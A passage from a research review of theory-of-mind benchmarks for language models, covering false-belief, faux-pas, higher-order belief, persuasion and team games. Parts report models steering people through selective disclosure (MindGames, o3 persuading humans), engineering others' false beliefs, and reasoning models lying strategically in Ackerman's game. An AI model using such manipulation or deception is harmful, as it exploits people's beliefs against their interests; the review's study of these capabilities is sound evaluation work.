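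|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say where a character will look | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Tell ironic remarks from sincere ones | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Work out what an indirect remark is asking for | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Explain lies, misdirection and similar remarks | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Recognise that a speaker offended someone unknowingly | Worse | Much worse | Better |

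On the irony test, GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, whereas Llama 2 misjudged some of each. Without the sincere remarks as a control, the two models would have seemed to share the same weakness.

A model can pass the false-belief test by situation tracking. Keeping track of who saw what is less useful for hints, but a model can rely on patterns in text instead. When a friend beside a closed window says, "It's a bit hot in here," the model may have learned that people who say this usually want the window open. Irony often involves an obvious mismatch between words and facts, such as praising the weather in a downpour. Misdirection is harder to handle with either shortcut, because someone who tells the truth expecting to be disbelieved has seen the same things, and says the same words, as someone who is simply honest.

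Most of these tests had been public for years, so Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4's scores on the new items didn't differ significantly from its scores on the old ones, so it probably hadn't just memorised published answers. It could still have learned the general form of each test.

The study also gave Ullman's altered false-belief stories to 757 people. GPT models did badly on them again, but people failed half of the alterations too. Ullman had assumed that anyone who understands minds could handle such changes, so the human result makes the failures somewhat weaker evidence that the models lack this understanding.

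### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but typically answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. The two GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses.

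Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer Lisa's ignorance at all. It might have identified ignorance as one possibility but been unable to rank it above the others. Or it might have identified ignorance as the most likely explanation but not committed to it, perhaps because its training discourages unsupported claims.

To decide between these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly without further prompting. This fits the third explanation best, since a model that couldn't make the inference, or couldn't rank the possibilities, should have struggled with the new question too. GPT-4's original answer was defensible because the story never states what Lisa knew, but the scoring treated its caution as a failure to understand.

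Llama 2 may have succeeded by attributing ignorance to everyone, since the correct answer to the key question is always that the speaker didn't know. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, Llama 2's advantage over people proved illusory, and they suspect this bias was the reason. A model could also answer correctly by tracking the situation, because Lisa wasn't there when Jill bought the curtains.

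### Five minds deep

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words and asked whether statements about the characters were true or false. They count the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so a statement they call sixth order contains five nested states and would be fifth order by the more common count.

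An invented story shows what such a statement demands. Paul is baking a cake for Lena's birthday. To keep it a surprise, Omar plans to tell Lena that Paul has forgotten the date. He explains the plan to Ruth, and Jack overhears them without being noticed. Now consider the statement "Jack knows that Ruth knows that Omar wants Lena to believe that Paul has forgotten her birthday." It is easiest to work outwards from the end:

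1. Paul has forgotten. This is false, but it only has to be what Lena is meant to believe.
2. Lena is to believe it, because Omar will tell her so.
3. Omar wants her to believe it, because he wants the cake to be a surprise.
4. Ruth knows that he wants this, because he explained the plan to her.
5. Jack knows that Ruth knows, because he heard the explanation.

The statement is true, but swapping Jack and Ruth in it makes it false, because Ruth doesn't know that Jack was listening. Both versions contain the same words, so matching words to the story won't distinguish them. A respondent can distinguish them by tracking the situation. Noting that Omar told Ruth and that Jack overheard unseen provides nearly all the information needed, and the story gives Omar's motive.

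| Nested states | Street's order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 3rd | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | 4th | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | 5th | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 5 | 6th | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Flan-PaLM is a Google model trained to follow instructions. PaLM, the same model without that training, scored 59%, and GPT-3.5 scored 52%, about what guessing would give. PaLM's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It answered "true" 73% of the time when the question mentioned "true" first and 47% of the time when "false" came first, while GPT-4's rate didn't change.

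The paper's best-known claim, which Hu and colleagues repeat in their review, is that GPT-4 outperforms adults at the sixth order. But the difference between GPT-4's 93% and adults' 82% is not statistically significant. Each order has only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four slightly different ways to get 56 results. With so few statements, two or three confusing ones would be enough to produce the dip in people's scores at the fourth order. Street and colleagues suggest instead that a new mental process might begin to help at the fifth.

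To calculate the human scores, the researchers had about 29,000 people each judge a single statement, then scored the majority's answer to each statement. If 60% of people were right about every statement, the human score would be 100%. GPT-4 therefore matched a crowd's score, and the average adult may well score lower.

Long sentences are hard to follow on any subject, so the test included factual statements of comparable complexity. GPT-4 got 94% of the factual statements right and people got 98%, compared with 89% and 90% for statements about mental states. Sentence length therefore doesn't explain all the errors, although the factual statements required only memory, while the others also required inference.

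*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on nine existing benchmarks. Seven generate text in the usual way. The other five are "typed decision models", which receive a list of options and return a choice and a probability for each option. In one benchmark, Hi-ToM, characters come and go while objects move between containers, and the questions nest beliefs up to four deep. Each question has 15 options, so guessing would score about 7%.

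GPT-5.6-Luna did best on Hi-ToM with 65%, followed by Jev-1.13, a typed model, with 60% and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with 56%. Llama 3.1 8B got 18%. With only 154 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. None of these models came close to a perfect score, which a short program could get by logging who was in the room for each move.

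### Who was in the room

Kim and colleagues' FANToM replaces the moving marble with a conversation. Suppose Priya leaves to take a call, and while she is away Omar tells Lena that his new dog is a greyhound. Priya comes back and the talk turns to something else. A model that has read the entire conversation then gets several questions about this one piece of information:

- What breed is Omar's dog?
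- What breed does Priya think it is?
- Does Priya know the breed?
- Who in the conversation knows it?
- Who heard Omar mention it?

The strictest score gives credit only if the model correctly answers every type of question about the same information. A model gets no credit if it says Priya doesn't know the dog's breed but then lists her among the people who know it. In 2023 the best models scored far below people on this measure, even when they reasoned step by step first.

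A model could still get full marks through situation tracking alone, because a record of who was present for each remark is enough to answer every question in the list. This makes the poor scores harder to interpret, since a model could understand that people don't know what they haven't heard and still fail by losing track of when Priya left.

In Chung and colleagues' comparison, Jev-1.13 got 80% on FANToM, GPT-3.5 78%, GPT-5.6-Luna 72% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 62%. These scores come from a short-context version with two options per question, and each question counts separately, so they may overstate the improvement since 2023. If errors were random, a model with 72% accuracy would get five linked questions right only about 20% of the time. The study doesn't report how often models got every linked question right, so it can't show how far newer models have closed the gap with people.

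### Stories picked because models fail them

A fixed test becomes easier to pass as models improve and its items spread across the internet. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories and searches for ones that a chosen model gets wrong. It builds each plot from simple events, such as someone entering a room, moving an object or telling another person something in private. It then extends the most promising plots in ways likely to cause more errors. On these stories, GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's as low as 0%.

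These numbers don't estimate how often the models misunderstand people in general, because the search selected stories that the targeted model tends to get wrong, and even a capable model would score low on a test built that way. They do show that a program can find many such stories. A later model's score would also depend on which model the search had targeted, so comparing it with the 2024 figures would be risky. Neither of the large 2026 comparisons includes ExploreToM, and its current difficulty is unclear.

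ExploreToM is also the clearest example of a test that a model could pass by situation tracking. Its program works out the correct answers by recording who witnessed or heard about each event, so a model that kept the same records would get every question right.

### Forty-six tasks, and one basic failure

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these batteries, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. Its 46 tasks cover emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. The researchers tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Every question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

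Most scores on non-literal language, which includes sarcasm, white lies and faux pas, fell between 80% and 95%. The multiple-choice format gives a model less opportunity to reply that the story is unclear, so the caution that lowered GPT-4's faux pas score would be harder to detect here.

The weakest area was perception, with a median score of about 20%. In one of its two tasks, two people look at an object with different pictures on different sides, and the model has to say what the other person sees. In the other, it has to work out how a set of objects looks from someone else's position. A score below 25% suggests that models systematically favor a wrong answer, perhaps the view from their own side. But a script generated 300 of the 500 perception questions by replacing nouns in five templates. One mistake about left and right could therefore recur dozens of times, so the 20% is weaker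 evidence about perspective-taking in general than the number of questions suggests. Geometric reasoning helps with both tasks, but keeping track of who was present doesn't, and neither task requires any idea of what the other person believes.

GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories about hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know task, which asks what characters know or will do given what they have perceived. In a typical hidden-emotion story, a teacher reads out a boy's grammatical mistakes, the class laughs, and he smiles and jokes about his writing. The correct answer is that he is sad. A model can infer this from the situation alone, because people are usually sad when their classmates laugh at them, whatever their faces show. Tracking the situation should help even more with See-Know questions, which depend on who looked and who didn't, yet GPT-5.1 got more than a third of them wrong. Pi and colleagues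 had found that GPT-4 also had trouble inferring what characters know from what they see.

Tong and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to write most of the questions and draft the answers, which people then checked and corrected. This gave the model an advantage, which makes the 62% more surprising and the 96% less impressive.

Children usually learn that others can like different foods well before they understand hidden feelings, but Tong and colleagues report the reverse pattern in several models. Qwen-7B scored 5% on a task about differing tastes and 71% on one about hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues infer that models imitate theory of mind through patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. That may be right, but the original test of tastes was for toddlers, who watched an adult react to food. Turning it into a written question with three wrong options changes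 what makes it difficult, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability that toddlers have.

Chung and colleagues tested models on 2,154 of the English CogToM questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 82%, Jev-1.13 81% and GPT-3.5 78%. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-Luna's 70.9%, and it beat the newer model on six of them. GPT-3.5's results are hard to explain, since another version of it was close to chance on Street and colleagues' statements, and the model did badly on Strachan and colleagues' faux pas test. I would want someone to repeat the comparison before concluding that models made no progress in three years. The study also includes no models from Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

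Jev-1.13 had the highest score in the table, 73.2%, but that score includes control questions, such as where an object really is. Without them, Jev-1.13 scores 69.1%, below GPT-3.5 at 70.9%. Averaging scores across the nine benchmarks also doesn't remove the shortcuts they contain.

### Does it help to reason step by step?

A model might avoid some of these errors by writing out who saw what before it answers. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) tested whether this step is necessary by comparing two kinds of extra training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward when the result is good. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers, in this study without any training to write out its reasoning.

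Reinforcement learning made a model with 7 billion parameters more accurate, and its written reasoning tracked the characters' beliefs in a form people could read and check. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer also became accurate, but their reasoning shrank to short, less meaningful text, which the paper calls "reasoning collapse". Supervised fine-tuning often matched or beat reinforcement learning. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks without spelling out anyone's beliefs.

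The paper's result concerns what a model writes, so it doesn't show that the models ignored beliefs. A model could reason about beliefs internally without writing that reasoning out, just as most adults can say where Sally will look without reciting what she saw.

Papers also disagree about whether the training teaches anything general. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning* reports that the gains carried over to other benchmarks, even for the small models. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about small models trained with reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, since many benchmarks use nearly the same plots about people leaving rooms and objects moving. A model could carry over what it learned between these benchmarks and still fail on a different kind of story.

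The 2026 paper *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* found that, among larger models, those trained to reason before answering cope better with changes to the stories. The large test batteries can't confirm this. Tong and colleagues told models to give only a letter, so GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know task by answering immediately. Reasoning first might well raise that score, because the model could write out the step from seeing to knowing. Nobody appears to have tried this on the See-Know questions.

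Reasons can also mislead a model. Chung and colleagues took 249 questions that Jev-1.13 had answered correctly and attached a written reason to each option. When the reasons matched their options, the model got 99% right. When the researchers swapped the reasons, so that the argument for the correct answer appeared beside a wrong one, accuracy fell to 25%. Adding irrelevant text instead left accuracy at 97%, so the extra length did not cause the drop. In a related experiment, all eight models tested chose a wrong answer paired with the right reason more often than the right answer paired with a wrong reason. Researchers supplied these reasons, and a model's own reasoning may affect it differently. Still, the results are grounds for not treating a sensible explanation as proof that the answer beside it is correct.

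### Contaminated tests and full marks

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Street and colleagues kept their stories out of the 2024 preprint to prevent this. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) then published the study in a journal under the same title, with all the questions in the supplement. The training data of models trained since then may include those questions, as well as Ullman's stories.

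Rewording a test only partly protects it from models trained on similar material. *Explore Theory of Mind* trained a model on its generated stories, and the model's accuracy on ToMi, an older false-belief benchmark, rose by 27 percentage points. Stories with similar plots were enough, without the ToMi questions themselves. The gain could reflect real learning or more practice with a shortcut, and the ToMi score alone isn't enough to tell which. *ToMBench* (2024), a battery on which GPT-4 scored about ten points below people, also raised the concern that models may rely on accidental patterns in the questions.

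Contamination is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5's 78% on CogToM, however, because the model dates from 2023 and the benchmark appeared in 2026. GPT-3.5 may have done well because many of the questions adapt familiar psychological tests, or because they are easy.

Easy questions are a separate problem because very high scores can't show which models understand more or which rely on shortcuts. On most questions in the CogToM tasks that earlier benchmarks had already covered, average accuracy across all 22 models is between 90% and 100%.

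The highest meaningful score may also be below 100%. Before the final revisions to CogToM, two trained annotators chose the same answer on only 72% of the questions in its hardest second-order belief task, and the researchers judged about 11% of those questions or their draft answers defective. They corrected or discarded these, but some of the remaining questions probably still have more than one reasonable answer. A model could score 90% on such questions and understand the stories as well as a careful reader does, while a perfect score might mean that it had learned the answer writers' preferences.

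## Using an inferred belief to predict, persuade and act

Asking a model "What does Sally think is in the box?" signals that Sally's thoughts matter. People rarely get such a cue in daily life, and most tests of applied theory of mind don't include one either. In these tests, the model has to make a prediction, a judgement or a move in a game, and notice without being told that someone's knowledge or wishes matter.

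### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

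Mary can't see into a closed can, so she doesn't know about the mould, has no reason to report it, and acts sensibly by paying for the can. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which would hint at what a character knows. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50% on average.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
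| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o almost always says correctly that people like Mary don't know the crucial fact, yet it usually calls their behaviour unreasonable. Its score of 15% on these judgements is too far below chance to come from guessing. It judges Mary as if she knew the fact, which resembles the "pure teleology" that Perner and colleagues attribute to young children.

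The last three models in the table reason before they answer, which helps somewhat. But GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI released a year earlier. Gu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5, so their results don't show whether the models of 2026 have closed the gap.

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look. The main character never knows the crucial fact, so a model that tends to answer "no" will do well without working out what the character knows. This may be why the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 92% on awareness and the 3-billion-parameter version only 62%.

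A model could also make the right prediction from a learned script, since people who carry a can to the cashier nearly always pay. The benchmark has no true-belief control, in which Mary has already opened the can, to show whether a model relies on the script or on her belief. Success on the behaviour question is therefore weak evidence that a model took into account Mary's ignorance of the mould. Failure is more informative, because a model that expects her to report the mould has favoured a fact she doesn't know over an obvious script.

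The judgement question is also somewhat ambiguous, because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts, and buying mouldy chips is only sensible in the first sense. This ambiguity could explain part of the drop between the second and third questions, but not the drop between the first and second.

### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three of the models. The most effective was to include the awareness question and the model's earlier answer to it in the prompt.

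| Model and question | No help | "Think step by step" | Reminded of its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

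With the reminder, all three models usually predicted behaviour correctly, so they could work out what followed from Mary's ignorance once it was pointed out. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o and Llama failed most of the judgement questions.

Step-by-step reasoning helped less because a model can produce a long chain of reasoning that leaves out what anyone knows. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry mainly about safety and call animal control, without addressing how he could know about the snake.

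The gap also depends on what the story is about. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour nearly as well as they judged awareness. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert around health and drugs. If so, those scores partly reflect caution about health topics.

### Asking before persuading

Mary's story contains everything the model needs, but in conversation a speaker often has to find out first what the other person knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out how to change someone's mental states so that that person acts differently.

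A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which may raise or lower safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best suits its preferences, given what it knows. It answers questions honestly but volunteers nothing. The persuader can send eight messages and cannot lie.

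In an invented game of this form, the target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Proposal | Known to the target | Unknown to the target | Value at the start | After two disclosures | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing it cares about | Slows development (+1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Nothing it cares about | Slows development (+1), raises trust (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
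| C | Raises trust (+1) | Speeds up development (−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing that A slows development and C speeds it up, while saying nothing about B. Disclosing everything makes B the top choice. Praising only A produces a tie between A and C, and the program then keeps its first choice, C. If the target liked fast development, the same two facts would count against A.

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader sees the target's preferences and knowledge from the start. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask. To estimate what luck alone would achieve, Moore and colleagues imagined a persuader who makes n disclosures, each drawn at random from the nine facts. Two of the facts are needed and two others ruin the attempt:

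P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts. The bracketed term is the chance of selecting both necessary facts among the remaining seven. Their product is highest when n is 6, at 7.5%.

The 124 human participants won 29% of games when the target's mind was hidden and 22% when it was revealed. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did not significantly beat a 10% baseline in hidden ones. Its exact score in hidden games is unclear because the reported differences conflict. It reportedly scored 11 points below people, which implies 18%, but 68 points below its own score in revealed games, which implies 10%.

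The model's main problem was that it rarely asked questions. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. None of the models tested asked about all of the target's knowledge and preferences in more than 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%. When the researchers made o1-preview choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of 20 hidden games. As with the reminder about Mary, the model could use a mental state once something prompted it to consider one.

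Moore and colleagues treat asking about both the target's knowledge and its preferences as necessary for consistent success. Under the game's rules, though, knowing the preferences seems to be enough. A persuader who knows them can disclose everything that favours A or counts against B and C, since repeating a fact the target already knows does no harm. This strategy doesn't require knowing what the target believes, so winning is better evidence that the persuader uses the target's desires than that it uses the target's beliefs.

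The human results are also hard to interpret. People did no better when they were shown the target's mental states, so discovering those states was probably not their main difficulty. Individual results ranged from no wins to a win in every game. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many of them didn't fully absorb the instructions.

### When the target is a person

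People can respond to charm, confidence or the number of arguments, which the program ignores. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and then replaced the program with people. Some role-played assigned preferences, and others acted on their own preferences.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
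|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Much like o1-preview, o3 failed against the program in the hidden condition. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. In hidden games with role-players, it asked about their knowledge or preferences an average of only 0.4 times.

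The researchers also calculated how the program would have responded to the facts disclosed in these conversations. In hidden games with role-players, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, so choosing the right facts can't explain much of the model's success. The figure for human persuaders was also 2%, even though people had won 29% of their games against the program itself, so a persuader who can plan around someone's mind may not do so when easier methods work.

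Some of those methods weren't manipulative. In a tie, the program always kept its first choice, whereas a person could agree to switch to the equally good option. Human targets could also volunteer what they wanted to know, which made questions less necessary. In 19% of games, human targets chose better for themselves than the program would have.

The results for people's own preferences are the least reliable. Moore and colleagues discarded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match preferences inferred from a survey, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. They also caution that o3's failure against the program might reflect weak multi-step planning, or trouble with a partner that volunteers no information, rather than a specific difficulty reasoning about minds. Each game started from scratch, so neither study tested whether a persuader can adapt to a partner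 over repeated games.

### Changing what someone sees

One can also change a belief without saying a word. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a list of goals to achieve by moving people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, the laptop must end up in the reception, and Olivia must believe that it is in the break room. The solution has three steps:

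1. Move Olivia and the laptop into the break room, where she sees it.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception.

Reversing the last two steps fails because Olivia would see the laptop being moved. Unlike the questions about Mary, these goals explicitly include beliefs, so the model doesn't have to realise that beliefs matter, but it does have to work out which events would cause them.

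The researchers adapted the story generator from *Explore Theory of Mind* to produce 600 tasks, some with second-order beliefs and some combining up to three goals. They also turned each task into a story with questions about the characters' beliefs. A model had to answer every question correctly to pass. The true-belief figures below are calculated from the study's published statistics.

| | True-belief goals achieved | False-belief goals achieved | Matching false-belief questions passed |
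|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |

Claude 3 Haiku did as well as people at giving characters true beliefs but almost never gave them a false one. It may have just put everything where the goals mentioned it while the characters watched. Slater and colleagues argue that even true-belief goals require theory of mind, because the characters have to witness the right events, but judging by Haiku's scores, these goals seem to require very little of it.

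The three models in the middle of the table passed more than 80% of the false-belief questions but achieved fewer than half of the corresponding goals. A model can answer questions about each belief separately, but when it acts, it can spoil one belief while creating another. GPT-5 shows no such gap. It even achieved the goals on 74 of the 102 false-belief tasks where it failed the questions. The researchers can't explain this, but suggest that training as an agent may have made tasks in this format easier.

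A fixed recipe (show the person the object, send her away, move the object) achieves the simplest false-belief goals. Combined and second-order goals need more planning, but situation tracking is still enough, as it was for the original ExploreToM questions. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts. Changing only the setting, for example from a hotel to a wedding reception, also changed GPT-5's success rate more than people's.

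The human baseline includes only people who had passed two practice tasks, and they used a drag-and-drop display instead of text. The characters also go wherever they are sent, while real people would be harder to direct, and nobody has a reason for wanting the beliefs in question.

### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model a player in the story. The model and its teammate B play against C and D. The model reads who put what in which container and who left the room, then learns which player will have to name a container's contents. It can ask someone, tell someone or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and a correct answer earns the answerer's team one point.

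Suppose the model's teammate, B, puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag, and B will have to name the bag's contents. The model should tell B about the ball, since doing so loses half a point but gains one. If nobody had touched the apple, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have lost half a point for no gain. A model that always tells its teammate what is in the bag therefore gets half of such cases wrong.

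Ackerman tested 28 models, some of which could reason before acting, and then ran two control experiments on the more capable models without reasoning. In one, the models read a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. In the other, they read the original story but answered a question about someone's knowledge or belief.

| What the model has to tell apart | Choosing an action | Choosing from a list of states | Answering a question |
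|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether the teammate knows them or has a false belief | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Whether an absent teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Whether a teammate or an opponent must answer | 61% | 77% | not tested |

The second and third rows suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a learned rule of telling a teammate who has left the room. In the second row, a teammate who knows the contents is still in the room and one with a false belief has left, so the rule gets every case right. In the third, the teammate has always left, so the rule scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% on the second and 60% on the third, close to the 100% and 50% expected from the rule. GPT-5.2 scored 98% on both, so it must have used a better method.

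Opus 4.6 correctly identified the teammate's false belief every time it was asked directly, but it still chose poorly. This shows the gap between stating a belief and applying it more clearly than the SimpleToM scores do, because the task includes both true and false beliefs, so a model can't succeed by always giving the same answer. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement when given the list of states, so knowing the states wasn't enough for them either.

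Ackerman writes that without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 performed no better than chance on any task. The control data don't fit this, since GPT-4o scored 90% on the task in the second row. But following the rule about absent teammates would be enough to get that score.

Reasoning helped most by stopping models from telling people what they already knew. In one story, B watched an orange go into the bag and then left. Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it had to act immediately, but when it reasoned first, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and it chose to pass. The best reasoning models were close to perfect on all four tasks.

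### Modelling oneself, and the load of changing beliefs

Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In a typical case, an agent, C, puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves while the others stay. The model is then asked what the box contains. Ackerman counts asking the teammate as the correct response, because someone may have changed the contents while the model was away.

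The points make that answer debatable. Asking guarantees a net half point. Passing and then saying "apple" earns p points on average, where p is the probability that the apple is still there, so asking is better only if p is below one half. Nothing in the story suggests that someone has probably moved the apple. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily, and a model could pass because it estimates that passing will score higher. Still, models averaged only 62% when asked whether they knew the contents for certain, and the points don't affect that question, so models do seem to have trouble treating themselves as a player who can miss things.

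Ackerman also tested whether the models were tracking beliefs. Some stories added events that changed nobody's knowledge, and these had small and inconsistent effects on models acting without reasoning. Other stories added changes of belief. For instance, someone took the apple out and put it back while B was away, so B's belief became false and then true again. These changes lowered scores on some of the tasks about other players, which suggests that the models track something relevant to belief. However, tracking the situation would also require more updates in these stories.

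The human baseline comes from ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman uses it only to show that the tasks are clear and can be done. The study covers one kind of game and tests mainly knowledge and belief, so the difference between modelling oneself and modelling others may not extend to emotions or desires.

### Interior knowledge, instrumental use

These games mostly reward using knowledge of someone's mind for one's own ends. In the invented MindGames example, the target would choose B, worth 2 to it, if it had full information, but the persuader wins by steering it to A, worth 1. "It dislikes fast development, so I won't mention B" combines interior and instrumental reference, and belongs in the top left of the two-by-two coding table. A high score therefore shows that a model can exploit what it knows about a mind, not that it cares about the person.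 SimpleToM's judgement question is an exception, because it only asks the model to judge Mary fairly.

Ackerman's game also rewards lying. If an opponent is about to answer correctly, the model can give up half a point to send a false tip that may make the other team lose a full point. Reasoning models did this more often and were better at choosing when to do it. But the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason. Such a model could correctly infer what its opponent believes and still not lie, which the game's measure of strategic deception would count as a failure.

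## Adapting to a partner, including another language model

The persuasion games started afresh each time, so no model could learn about a partner and adapt to it. Repeated games allow this. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict what a partner will do, from "functional theory of mind", the ability to respond well to what the partner does. Repeated games require both. People who can predict a partner usually act on the prediction, so for people a test of prediction is often enough. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model, and that most benchmarks are "broken" because they test only prediction.

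### Paper against rock

Suppose a partner plays rock in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who always chooses paper earns 100 points. Compared with paper, each round of rock costs 1 point and each round of scissors costs 2. A player who chooses rock in a share r of the rounds and scissors in a share s therefore gives up, on average:

loss per round = r + 2s

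A player who uses all three moves equally often scores, on average, 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 point per round less than the best possible, so their total is about zero. Riemer and colleagues call the gap between the best possible total and the actual total "regret", and use it to measure functional theory of mind.

In their experiment, each partner repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds. The models chose their own moves and separately predicted the partner's. The table compares the points each player lost with the points it would have lost by always playing the best reply to its own predictions.

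| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost if it had followed them | Points actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 5 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 5 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 54 | 7 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but missed almost all of the available points. Its few wrong predictions can't explain this. Against rock, a player who wrongly expects scissors plays rock and ties, while one who wrongly expects paper plays scissors and loses. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, and about three of them lower it by 5.

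The high prediction scores may overstate how well the models could predict their opponents. Mixtral scored 96.7% when continuing a written record of the game, but after a long run of "rock" it could score that high by copying the pattern. When the researchers asked for the prediction as a question, accuracy fell to 60%, and when the model reasoned first, it fell to 34%, about chance.

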